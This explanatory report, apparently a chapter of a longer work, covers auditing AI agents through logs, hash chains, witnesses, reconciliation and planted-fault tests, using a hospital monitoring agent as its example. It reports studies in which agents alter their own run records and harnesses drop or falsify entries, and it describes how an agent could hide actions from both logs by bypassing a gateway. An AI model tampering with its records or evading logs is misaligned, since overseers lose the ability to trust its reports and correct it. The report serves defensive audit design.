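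The model's output varies too. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same input can lead to different tool calls. The vendor may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the original run. Small differences grow over a long run, because an agent that opens laboratory results first, for example, has a different context for every later choice.

When rerunning the agent, the auditor can feed it stored pages in place of the live service, so the model starts from the same evidence. But the store contains only the pages the agent requested in the original run. If the agent requests a different page in the new run, the auditor has to invent a response or stop.

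Wang and colleagues note that a log alone can't establish whether an action depended on a particular observation. One way to find out is to rerun the agent without that observation and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose the auditor shows the agent the same error page 20 times and it raises an alert 17 times. This suggests that the agent usually notices the error, but the auditor still can't tell whether it did on 14 September.

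The word "replay" can be misleading. Khan and K S report that two replays of their 42,398-event record produced identical results, but they reran only their analysis software on the stored events, not the coding agent. Another auditor can use this kind of replay to check the analysis, but not to find anything the recorder left out. An operator whose supplier advertises "deterministic replay" should ask whether it repeats the analysis or the agent's run.

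### Storing the content or its hash

The operator therefore has to save what the tools returned at the time. Text takes up little storage. If every status page were 60 kilobytes, the hospital group's 12,000 checks a month would take up about 720 megabytes. Protecting patient data is harder, because a full record would copy it. Storing only a hash of each page is one partial solution.

A *hash* is a short string that a program calculates from a piece of data. SHA-256, the method in Sharif's format, gives a 64-character hash for a page of any size, and changing one letter of the page produces a completely different hash. If the group stores only the hash and someone later supplies the page, the auditor can hash it to confirm that it is the same page. But the auditor can't reconstruct the page from the hash, and because many status pages include the current time, nobody else is likely to have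 an identical copy. Unless the service archived exactly what it sent, the group could prove that the agent received something but couldn't find out what it was.

The harness should also separately hash the text it received and the text it passed to the model. If the hashes differ, the auditor knows to look for a cut or a rewrite. In the 03:14 check, a hash of the full page alone would match the service's copy, even though the model received only a third of the page.

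Hashes aren't perfectly private, even though Sharif describes them as impossible to reverse. Anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the recorded hash. If a tool returns only "patient found" or "patient not found", hashing both reveals which one the tool returned. Adding a random value before hashing prevents this as long as the value stays secret. Khan and K S do this for file names, but Sharif's format doesn't require it for tool responses.

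Both proposals for internet standards favour storing hashes in the log. Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from audit records, but allows the operator to keep them in a separate system with access controls. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want records to be able to refer to tool outputs by hash, and want the content encrypted for a particular auditor when it has to be in the record. Under either design, the group can delete a patient's data from the content store and keep the log entry. The auditor would still know that the agent received a response at 03:14, but could no longer judge whether the agent should have raised an alert.

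Secrets can appear in a record outside what the tools return. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw log entries from 16 of the 45 sessions. Of these, 654 were the agent's own messages, 628 were instructions to tools and 44 were prompts from the developer. The agent had repeated secrets in its messages and passed them into commands, so an operator who masked only the returned pages would miss them.

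Their own record contained no such strings and took up about a fifth of the space of the raw transcripts, largely because it left out the content of messages, commands and tool outputs. That is enough to establish which steps the agent took and in what order, but it would not be enough to check the hospital group's outage rule.

Records that leave out content can still pose a privacy risk. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that the identifiers linking records across services can also be used to follow a person from one service to another. They suggest using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to link the records.

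How long to keep the content depends on how late a problem might be discovered. OpenAI took 55 days to document the Medicare break-in, so a store that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the relevant records by then. The group could set a different period for each source. Ordinary status pages contain little personal data, so keeping them for a year would do little harm, while error logs that may contain text from patient files justify a shorter period and tighter access.

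### What the law and draft standards require

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. The Act doesn't specify which data to record, so that depends on the system's purpose and the risk assessment (AAI Institute, *Record-keeping*).

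Two other articles cover how long to keep the logs. Baig and Kazmi's *Article 19* summarises the rule that providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the hospital group's agent were high-risk, the group would have to keep its harness logs, but not reasoning that the model vendor never handed over.

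These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* is 2 August 2028. An agent that only checks whether hospital websites work may well fall outside both groups.

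No settled technical standard fills in the details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025, so an operator should confirm that it has been published before accepting a supplier's claim to meet it. The proposals by Sharif and by Kuehlewind and Birkholz are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and has adopted neither. Such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. Sharif's expires on 19 February 2027 and the other on 19 November 2026.

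Sharif's draft is also unreliable on the law. The August 2026 revision still gives August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, although the Omnibus had already postponed them. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, which contains no retention period. The draft recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems, so an operator who followed it would still exceed the Act's minimum.

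None of these texts requires an operator to keep a readable copy of everything an agent observed. Sharif's format comes closest, since it requires an entry for each tool response with a hash of the returned content. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe records of actions, conversations and permissions, but leave the exact fields to later specifications. The AI Act requires input data in the log only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and only when a search led to a match. If such a system fails to recognise somebody, the Act's minimum log need not contain that person's image. The same gap would arise when a monitoring agent misses an outage, so the hospital group has to require the returned content in its own logging rules.

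## Protecting the record and finding what is missing from it

By October the hospital group may have a log with every field its rules require. Before using it to judge what the agent did in September, an auditor has to check whether anyone has changed the log since and whether it includes everything that happened. Cryptography is good at exposing changes but does little to reveal an event that nobody entered, so the auditor also needs a second record to compare with the log.

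### A hash chain over three entries

The group could protect its log with a *hash chain*, in which each entry has its own hash that depends on the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, calculates each hash from the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its content. The group could instead hash the whole file, but it would have to rehash the file after every new entry, and a mismatch wouldn't show where the change was.

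Here are three entries from the night of 14 September. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Number | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:10, appointment booking, normal | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | 03:14, prescription renewals, error | 7a1c | e94b |
| 3 | 03:20, laboratory results, normal | e94b | 25d0 |

Suppose somebody changes "error" to "normal" in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash gets c386, which doesn't match the e94b in the log. If the editor replaces e94b with c386, entry 2 is consistent again, but entry 3 still has e94b as its previous hash. Correcting that changes the input for entry 3's own hash, which becomes 91f7. To hide the change, the editor therefore has to recalculate every hash from entry 2 up to the *head*, the hash of the latest entry.

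The checking program in aiAuthZ recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break and its type, which can be a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash, or an entry that doesn't match its own hash. A break doesn't prove tampering. According to *enclawed* (2026), which describes a security layer for AI assistants, two processes that write at the same moment can use the same entry as their predecessor, and the chain then fails although nobody has changed anything. Its recorder prevents this by queuing all writes. The hospital group would need such a queue if several subagents' checks went into one log.

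If the chain covers only hashes of the content, as in aiAuthZ, deleting stored patient data doesn't break it. The program records the erasure as a new entry in the chain.

### Resealing a shortened log

Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the whole chain, because calculating an ordinary hash requires no secret. To hide the prescription error, the record-keeper deletes entry 2, renumbers entry 3 as 2 and recalculates its hash from 7a1c. The log now has two entries, and every hash in it is correct. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, about an open-source recorder that Brian Kuan wrote for AI agents, warns that someone could remove an embarrassing day from a log this way.

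Removing entries from the end is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs made with AI, points out that a valid chain cut off at any point is still valid. The record-keeper doesn't have to recalculate anything, and the result looks like the log of a shorter run.

The remedy is a *witness*, a party outside the record-keeper's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the head hash. Suppose the witness stored "3 entries, 25d0" at 03:30. The resealed log has only two entries, which reveals the deletion. If the record-keeper adds a harmless entry to restore the count, the head hash will no longer be 25d0, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different log with the same SHA-256 hash.

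The witness doesn't need access to the entries, so using one doesn't expose patient data. For the same reason, it can't restore deleted entries. A series of stored values helps locate a change. If the log matches what the witness stored at 02:30 but not what it stored at 03:30, somebody altered the entries from that hour.

Entries written since the witness last stored a value have no such protection. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) excludes them from the guarantees it proves for a similar log, and notes that the interval between checkpoints limits their number. The hospital group's agent makes 12,000 checks in 30 days. If the witness stored a value every hour, up to about 17 entries would be unprotected, and if it stored one every day, up to about 400 would be.

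Help Net Security notes that a witness run by the hospital group can reassure the group but proves nothing to anyone else. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about a tamper-evident log that the operator controls, since the reader still has to trust the operator. Kuan has a commercial interest in this argument because he plans to fund his project with a hosted witness service, but the argument follows from how chains work. A hospital group could instead send the two values to its outside auditor. Some designs, such as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), publish hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties keep jointly.

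### Keys and signatures

Another way to prevent resealing is to use a *keyed hash*, which mixes a secret key into the calculation so that nobody without the key can produce a valid hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a chain of keyed hashes on logs of ten entries. Each attack changed a field, deleted the middle entry, swapped the first two entries, replaced a hash with random characters, or forged the first entry and adjusted the second to fit. The chain exposed all 500 attempts, 100 of each kind.

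This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulated attacker never had the key, and without the key the result follows from the design. None of the five attacks cut off the end of the log, which an attacker can do without the key.

Another drawback of a keyed hash is that the auditor needs the same key to check the log and could use it to forge entries. A *digital signature* avoids this by using two keys. The harness signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature but not to create one. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text, so if the group's IT department holds that key, it can still delete an entry, reseal the log and sign the new version.

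Researchers were working on these problems long before AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces linked hashes back to Haber and Stornetta, who used them to show when documents existed. Schneier and Kelsey later developed a method for protecting logs on a computer that an attacker might take over. After each entry, the computer derives a new key from the old one and then erases the old one. An intruder finds only the current key and can't use it to forge earlier entries. If an agent gained administrator rights halfway through a run, this method would protect the entries logged before that point, but the agent could forge any logged afterward.

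The harness therefore has to seal entries as it writes them. Nian and colleagues point out that a late signature covers only the time from the date of signing. If the hospital group signs its September log on 5 October, the signature can't show that nobody edited the log before then.

### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

To prove with a hash chain that one entry belongs to the log, the record-keeper has to produce all the later ones up to the head. That is slow for a long log, and it may reveal entries that the auditor has no right to see. A *Merkle tree* solves both problems. The program hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the *root*, remains. With four entries:

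H₁₂ = hash(H₁, H₂)

H₃₄ = hash(H₃, H₄)

root = hash(H₁₂, H₃₄)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the record-keeper gives the auditor the entry with H₄ and H₁₂, without showing the text of any other entry. The auditor calculates H₃ from the entry, then H₃₄ and the root, and compares this root with one that a witness stored. The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in length, so 14 hashes are enough for a log of 12,000 entries.

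According to NovaFabric, Crosby and Wallach developed a tree that also provides short proofs that a later version of a log contains an earlier one unchanged. A witness that stored the root on Monday can use such a proof on Tuesday to confirm that the record-keeper has only added entries.

*Certificate Transparency* applies this to the whole web. Websites prove their identity to browsers with digital certificates, and Certificate Transparency records these certificates in public logs. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in the site's name.

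A log operator can still cheat by showing different people two versions of the log, each with correct hashes, which is called a *split view*. For example, the hospital group might show its own security team the full log and a regulator a cleaned-up one. The designers of Certificate Transparency recognised this risk and wanted recipients to compare their roots, but they didn't specify how. Syta and colleagues later proposed that several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it, and NovaFabric uses this method. A split view would then require the witnesses to sign two conflicting versions.

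### Four levels of integrity and their cost

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Level | Protection | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry invalidates the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system |

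The harness writes the hospital group's log and the agent can't edit it, but the log has no hashes. It is therefore at Level 1 if the storage blocks deletions by everyone, including administrators, and at Level 0 otherwise.

The scale is useful as a quick description, but the levels don't strictly build on each other. Someone can delete an entry from a Level 2 log in ordinary storage and reseal the chain, which Level 1 storage would prevent. The scale also has no level for a witness. A log that the operator signs with its own key and could later replace gets the same Level 3 rating as a log whose head hash an outsider stores every hour. An auditor should also ask who holds the signing key and who, if anyone, stores the head hash.

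Checking and recording each tool call adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report measurements from Aegis, a program some of them built that checks each call before it runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. It was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the calls and 23.1 for 99%. They compare this with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. For the hospital group, 12,000 checks at 8.3 milliseconds each would add up to about 100 seconds a month.

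That figure covers the whole program, which also examines the content of each call and decides whether to allow it. In a test with 500 harmless calls, it raised a false alarm on six (1.2%). If a false alarm blocked a monitoring agent's call, the agent would miss a check, so an operator who only wants a record might prefer to leave blocking off.

### A valid seal on a false record

A seal protects an entry only from changes made after the recorder seals it. It will preserve an entry that was already false, and it cannot help with events the recorder never entered. Agent Flight Recorder acknowledges these limits and lists completeness as a non-goal.

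Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain detects false records written by the harness itself. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent's harness, and made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's verification.

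Harnesses also leave things out when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent three, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Overall, Dai and colleagues found misleading records in only 33 of 365 cases where they had not altered anything, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent. But the affected records looked complete and orderly, so a reader couldn't have told which ones they were.

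Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three had an append-only log, but the same software wrote it, and the other thirteen lacked even that. The researchers used a language model to classify the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another vendor gave the same classification for 15 of the 16. Human annotators re-checked some of the audit, but not this part.

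Zhao's argument about two histories with identical logs therefore applies to sealed logs too. Leaving out a forbidden action changes neither the signatures on the remaining entries nor the hashes that a witness receives. If the 03:14 entry was logged and later deleted, a witness can expose the deletion, but it can't detect that the harness never logged the check.

### Keeping the agent away from the record

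In *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, a 2026 preprint, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found that most of the agents they tested could alter the records of their own runs. An agent must therefore not be able to write to the record used to judge it.

A rule that the agent can't write to its log must also stop it from deleting entries, switching off the recorder or using the recorder's signing key. If the log is a file on the machine where the agent runs commands, an instruction not to touch it won't prevent the agent from changing it. The entries should go to outside storage that the agent's account has no rights to, and the agent should have no access to the signing key. In aiAuthZ, the machine that runs the agent holds neither the keys nor the rules that limit the agent. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents involving groups of agents, places its recorders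 at points that agents' actions have to pass through, such as calls to the model, calls to tools and messages to other agents. The recorders keep their signing keys in a protected part of the processor and don't act on the text they record, so hidden instructions in a web page can't make them skip an entry.

The agent's own account can still be part of the evidence. For example, only the agent can give its reason for skipping a service. The harness can copy that statement into the record, where the agent can't change it, and label it as the agent's.

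Whether the operator may write to the record depends on who will rely on the audit. If the hospital group only wants to know whether its agent works, a log that its own IT department controls may be enough. If a patient's lawyer or a regulator will rely on the result, some of the evidence should be outside the group's control, because the group also has an interest in the outcome.

### Matching two records

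The best way to find missing entries is *reconciliation*, which means matching each entry in one record with its effect in an independent record. For example, if a monitoring agent logs "read the prescription page, 03:14", the log of the gateway that carried the request should have a matching entry. The auditor has to check in both directions. Comparing the agent's log against the gateway's reveals reads that the agent claimed but the gateway has no record of, and the reverse comparison reveals requests missing from the agent's log. Zhao notes that financial auditors also treat these as separate questions, which they call *occurrence* and *completeness*.

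Dai and colleagues measured how well a separate ledger reveals changes to a harness's records. The ledger recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the programs that the harness started. They carefully altered copies of the harness's records by removing, rewriting or adding one item, then compared each record with the ledger. In runs with a model from a vendor they hadn't used before, and with the comparison rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model vendor's stored copy of the calls matched the ledger exactly.

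Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger. In a similar set of 115 altered records, the best of three language models caught 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A majority vote of human readers caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. All the runs were coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, and the researchers controlled the ledger. A hospital group with 30 days of traffic and several kinds of log would probably find matching harder.

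Consecutive numbering, which HANSARD's recorders use on each channel, also helps find missing records. A gap in the gateway's numbering reveals a lost request even if the request appears in no other record, but only for traffic that passes through the gateway.

Suppose the hospital group's agent has logged 12,000 reads in a month, the gateway has logged 11,500, and 11,200 appear in both.

| Agent's log | Gateway's log | Reads | Possible explanations |
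|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 11,200 | The agent requested the page |
| Yes | No | 800 | The agent invented the read, used a saved copy or bypassed the gateway; the gateway lost the entry |
| No | Yes | 300 | The agent left out the read; its log lost the entry; somebody else used its account |

Together, the two logs contain 12,000 + 11,500 − 11,200 = 12,300 different reads.

The auditor should check that the mismatches are real before drawing conclusions from them. In the 03:14 check from the previous section, the agent's transcript had one request but the harness had tried twice, so the gateway would have had two entries for one read. Clocks that differ by a few seconds can also create false mismatches if the auditor matches entries by time. A shared identifier in both logs avoids most of these errors. The 11,200 matches show that a request went out, but not that the whole page reached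 the model.

Even a real mismatch may have an innocent explanation. In another part of Zhao's email example, the agent has a correctly signed log of three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost its entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao would call the fourth email undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's log of connecting programs, shows who sent it. The hospital group's 300 unexplained requests also need to be treated as undecidable until another record shows who made them.

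The importance of the 800 unmatched entries depends on how they are distributed. If the agent's log shows two reads per service per day, a required daily check lacks support from the gateway's log only when both reads are unmatched. If the 800 were scattered at random, about 27 of the 6,000 required checks would lack that support. If they came in pairs, for example because the gateway never saw certain services at all, 400 would. Both logs would then support 93.3% of required checks instead of 99.6%, although the monthly totals would be identical. An auditor should therefore list the unmatched entries by service and day before considering the total.

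### Estimating what both records missed

Reconciliation can't find reads that are missing from both logs, but it may be possible to estimate how many there are. Biologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the fish in a later catch have marks, the biologists conclude that they marked about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

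Here the agent's log is the first catch and the gateway's log is the second. The gateway recorded 11,200 of the 12,000 reads in the agent's log, or 93.3%. If it recorded the same share of all the reads that took place, then its 11,500 entries are 93.3% of the total:

estimated total = 12,000 × 11,500 / 11,200 ≈ 12,321

The two logs together contain 12,300 different reads, so about 21 are missing from both. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the usual formula gives a 95% range of roughly 12 to 31 because of chance.

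The most important assumption is *independence*, meaning that whether one recorder caught a read has no connection with whether the other did. Recorders in the same organisation often share a weakness, such as a disk they both write to, and the method can't reveal reads that both miss because of it. If that disk is full on a day when the agent makes 400 reads, neither log will have any of them. The three counts in the formula stay the same, so the estimate is still 12,321 when the true number is about 12,721.

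Weaker connections between the recorders cause the same kind of error. If both tend to lose entries when traffic is heavy, a read missing from one is more likely to be missing from the other, and the estimate comes out too low. An agent can also deliberately hide a read from both by avoiding the gateway and leaving the read out of its own log. A low estimate is therefore never good evidence for a claim such as "the agent never opened patient records".

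Other errors make the estimate too high. If the auditor overlooks 1% of the true matches, the overlap drops to 11,088 and the estimate of reads missing from both logs rises to 34. Entries that don't belong in the comparison have a larger effect. Suppose 700 of the agent's 800 unmatched reads came from saved copies, which never generate a request. Without them, the agent's log has 11,300 reads and the estimate falls from 21 to about 3. An auditor should therefore sort out the unmatched entries before calculating the estimate.

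The estimate is most useful as a warning. A large number means that at least one log is unreliable or the matching is wrong. A small one is reassuring only if the two recorders have separate software, storage and administrators, and nothing can bypass both. A third record, such as the logs of the services themselves, would be a better test. If those logs contain many reads that the other two lack, the recorders share a blind spot.

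### When the log itself is gone

Sometimes an auditor knows that records are missing but can't recover them. Kuan told Help Net Security that, by Hugging Face's own account, only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved after the July break-in there. Nian and colleagues describe experiments on how much an auditor can learn when only the agents' final text survives.

The experiments used an invisible watermark. Each agent in a group has its own secret key, which determines how the method slightly shifts the probabilities with which the agent's model chooses tokens. An auditor with the keys moves a window along the finished text, measures how well each stretch fits each key, and looks for the points where the best fit changes. This shows which agent wrote each part and the order of the parts, even without names or logs.

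Nian and colleagues tested groups of four to six agents that passed work along a chain, through a central agent, or down a tree. Their method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The sections it identified overlapped with the real ones by 81% to 84%, and it scored 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1 for the order of the sections. They also damaged the evidence in three ways: removing all agent identifiers, shuffling the boundaries between turns, and replacing sensitive details with placeholders. With all identifiers removed, the method still correctly attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the output at the level of whole agents, while the comparison methods managed at most 4.2%. An error rate above 75% is still too high for settling a dispute.

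An operator has to install the watermark before the agents write anything, and the watermark needs access to how the model chooses its tokens, which many vendors don't offer. Nian and colleagues tested accidental damage but not deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, and they say the method can neither show whether an agent followed a rule nor repair an altered record. If four subagents wrote the hospital group's daily summary, an auditor might learn from the watermark which of them wrote "all 50 services normal", but not whether that subagent had opened any of the 50 pages.

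## Testing whether the agent notices what it should

If the hospital group's logs match and contain the full text of every page the agent received, the auditor knows what the agent read, but not whether it noticed what mattered. The group also doesn't know how many faults the agent's 60 alerts missed. *Planted-event testing* gets around this by having the auditor place a known number of faults in the environment, keep a private list of them, and count how many the agent reports.

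Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, ran such tests in simulation. They built ten imitation web applications, including email, a calendar and share trading, and played scripted events in them while an agent kept watch. In one of the 100 tasks, the agent had to watch a jobs page, apply for any new role that required a certain piece of software, and tell the user. Agents completed between 46% and 75% of the tasks, depending on the model and the harness. Newer models have come out since GPT-5.4, the newest in the study, so current agents may do better. The researchers' task design is still a useful guide for testing on live services.

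### How to plant an event

The auditor starts by writing down which events count and what counts as reporting them. For the hospital group, an event might be a notice on the prescription page that renewals aren't reaching pharmacies, and a report might be an alert that names the service and the problem within 15 minutes of the agent reading the notice. Vague definitions make the results impossible to score. In one SentinelBench task, the agent had to send an alert about failures in payment processing. Some background messages mentioned trouble on the checkout page, which an agent could reasonably have counted, so Maldaner and colleagues replaced those messages.

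The source of the test events also matters. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested programs that AI agents had written, including the checks those programs use to notice their own failures. They changed the programs' environment and recorded which failures the checks missed. In the arcade game Seaquest, the checks missed 39% of failures after changes the researchers had designed, but 59% after changes from isolated sessions that had no information about the programs. The hospital group should therefore get some of its test faults from people who don't know how its agent works.

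Next, the auditor places the events at random, because a person choosing by hand would probably favour important services and office hours, which the agent may also favour. In a month, 60 faults would affect 1% of the 6,000 combinations of service and day. The auditor also has to decide how long each fault lasts. If the agent checks a service every 12 hours, a one-hour fault has only a one in twelve chance of coinciding with a check. Only a fault that is visible all day is certain to reveal that the agent skipped its daily check. The auditor can plant shorter faults too, but should report them separately.

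Somebody then has to use the agent's own account, pages and size limits to confirm that the agent could have detected each fault. Otherwise, a fault that never appeared on the page would count as a miss. Maldaner and colleagues used automated checks for this and attempted most of the tasks by hand. They found, among other things, that one application didn't display correctly when a search had no results.

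Faults planted to test the agent must look like real ones. The safest wording comes from past incidents, and the faults should not appear at regular intervals or have "test" in an address. The agent's other sources must also be consistent with the planted fault. If a planted notice on a page states that renewals have stopped, but the delivery queue shows them arriving, a careful agent may rightly dismiss the notice.

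The test also needs periods with nothing to report, because an agent that sends an alert about every service every day would find all 60 faults but be useless. In 20 of the SentinelBench tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it keeps watching until the end. Without these tasks, an agent could do well by always announcing the event shortly before time ran out.

Removing planted faults safely takes the most care in a hospital. The gateway can add a notice to the copy of the page that the agent receives, so that patients and staff see only the real page. The auditor holds back alerts that match a planted fault and lets all others through. If a real fault hits the same service, the planted one has to disappear at once. An agent with permission to restart servers might restart a healthy one, so the harness should simulate such actions for the affected service.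 Afterwards, the group has to correct the daily summaries and the agent's notes, or a later run may treat the invented outage as real.

Before the test begins, the auditor should give an outside witness a hash of the list of faults, so that nobody can later quietly drop the faults that the agent missed.

### The hospital group's result

Suppose the group plants 60 faults. The transcripts show that the evidence for 54 of them entered the agent's context, and the agent reported 51 of those.

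detection = (read / planted) × (reported / read) = 54/60 × 51/54 = 85%

The 95% interval for the share of faults the agent reports runs from about 74% to 92%, allowing for chance in which faults the auditor planted. Planting four times as many faults would narrow it to between 80% and 89% if the agent reported the same share. Even if the agent had reported all 60 faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

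These ranges assume that the faults are independent. If 20 of the 60 are copies of one notice, the agent may catch or miss them together, so the test provides less information than 60 independent faults would. In the study by Cao and colleagues, five of the changes accounted for 187 of 295 failures in Seaquest.

The group can now use its 60 alerts to make a better guess at the total number of faults. If all the alerts were about real faults and the agent catches 85% of faults, there were about 60 / 0.85 ≈ 71, or between 65 and 81 across the interval for the catch rate. This holds only if real faults are as easy to notice as planted ones.

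The two factors in the formula need different repairs. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* makes a similar division, describing airport screeners' work as visual search followed by a decision. For the six faults that never entered the agent's context, the group should check the gateway's log to see whether the agent requested the page. If it didn't, the harness could keep a list of services still due for a check. If it did, the harness may have cut off the notice, as in the 03:14 check, and a stronger model wouldn't help.

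Better tools can greatly improve an agent's monitoring. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched their tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% of them with a tool that paused for a chosen time. It completed 69%, at about a tenth of the cost, with a tool that waited for the page to meet a condition.

For the three faults that the agent read but didn't report, the group should review the agent's instructions and perhaps the model. Cao and colleagues found that explaining the purpose of the monitoring can help. They told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that its checks were the only thing that would call it back when a program failed. The share of failures its checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% to 100%.

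If the group could fix only one factor, perfect reading would raise detection to 94%, and perfect reporting would raise it to 90%.

The 85% also applies only to the kinds of fault in the test, in the proportions the auditor chose. Suppose the 60 faults were of two kinds:

| Kind of fault | Planted | Reported | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page doesn't load | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |
| The page loads, but a notice says the service is down | 20 | 12 | 60% |

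The agent would catch about 79% of real faults if they divide equally between these kinds, but little more than 60% if nearly all are of the second kind. The group should therefore report a rate for each kind. It should also list the kinds it left out, because the test doesn't show how well the agent catches faults that nobody planted, such as a page with the wrong clinic's opening hours.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

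Airports have tested their security screeners with planted events for years. *Threat image projection* inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images. After correction for the extra misses included in that sample, 34% of the images looked unrealistic, because the item was badly placed or aligned or because no terrorist would have hidden it there. The rate was 8% for threats in bags and suitcases and 65% for threats among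 loose items in a tray. The researchers conclude that the hit rate probably overestimates how often screeners would catch real threats. They consider it more reliable for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

That second use also suits monitoring agents. If the hospital group gives two models the same 60 faults and one reports 51 and the other 35, the difference is informative even if all the faults are somewhat too easy. The first model's 85% detection rate deserves the same suspicion as the airport's 88%. The group could ask staff who know the services to rate planted and real faults without telling them which is which.

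However, the airport method covers less of a monitoring agent's job than of a screener's. The conveyor belt brings every bag to the screener, so a projected threat tests whether they find and recognise it in an image already in front of them. A monitoring agent chooses which pages to open, and may never open the one with the fault. Some of projection's benefits also depend on human psychology. People get worse at spotting threats because real ones are so rare, and frequent practice with feedback is supposed to counteract this. An agent's model doesn't learn from an ordinary run. If the harness saves the feedback in the agent's notes, the agent may learn to recognise planted faults instead of real ones.

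### Sampling what the agent dismissed

Lawyers estimate what a search has missed without planting any documents. Parties to a US lawsuit must make a reasonable search for relevant documents, often using software to sort a large collection. To check the result, they read a random sample of the documents the search left out and calculate the *elusion*, the share of those documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents gives a 2% margin of error with 95% confidence, and that sample size became unusually popular in the profession.

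The hospital group could do the same with stored pages. Suppose each of its 60 alerts came from a separate check, which leaves 11,940 checks without an alert. Reviewers read 2,399 of these and find 12 (0.5%) that the agent should have reported. At that rate, the agent would have missed about 60 reports across all 11,940 checks, so its *recall*, the share of reportable cases it found, is only about 50%.

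So elusion can be low even when recall is poor, and its margin of error is easy to misread. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and commentators for grossly exaggerating how precisely such samples can measure recall. Here, a 2% margin on 11,940 checks would be 239 checks, four times the number of alerts. A more exact calculation gives roughly 35 to 100 missed reports and a recall between 38% and 63%. Even if the reviewers had found no missed reports, the unread checks could still contain about 15, and recall could be as low as 80%.

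Unlike a set of planted faults, the sample contains whatever real events occurred, including kinds that nobody thought of. But the method works only if the group kept the content that the agent received. A lawyer's collection is complete before the search begins, whereas a page that the agent never opened is usually not in any collection. Sampling can therefore estimate the reporting factor but not the reading factor.

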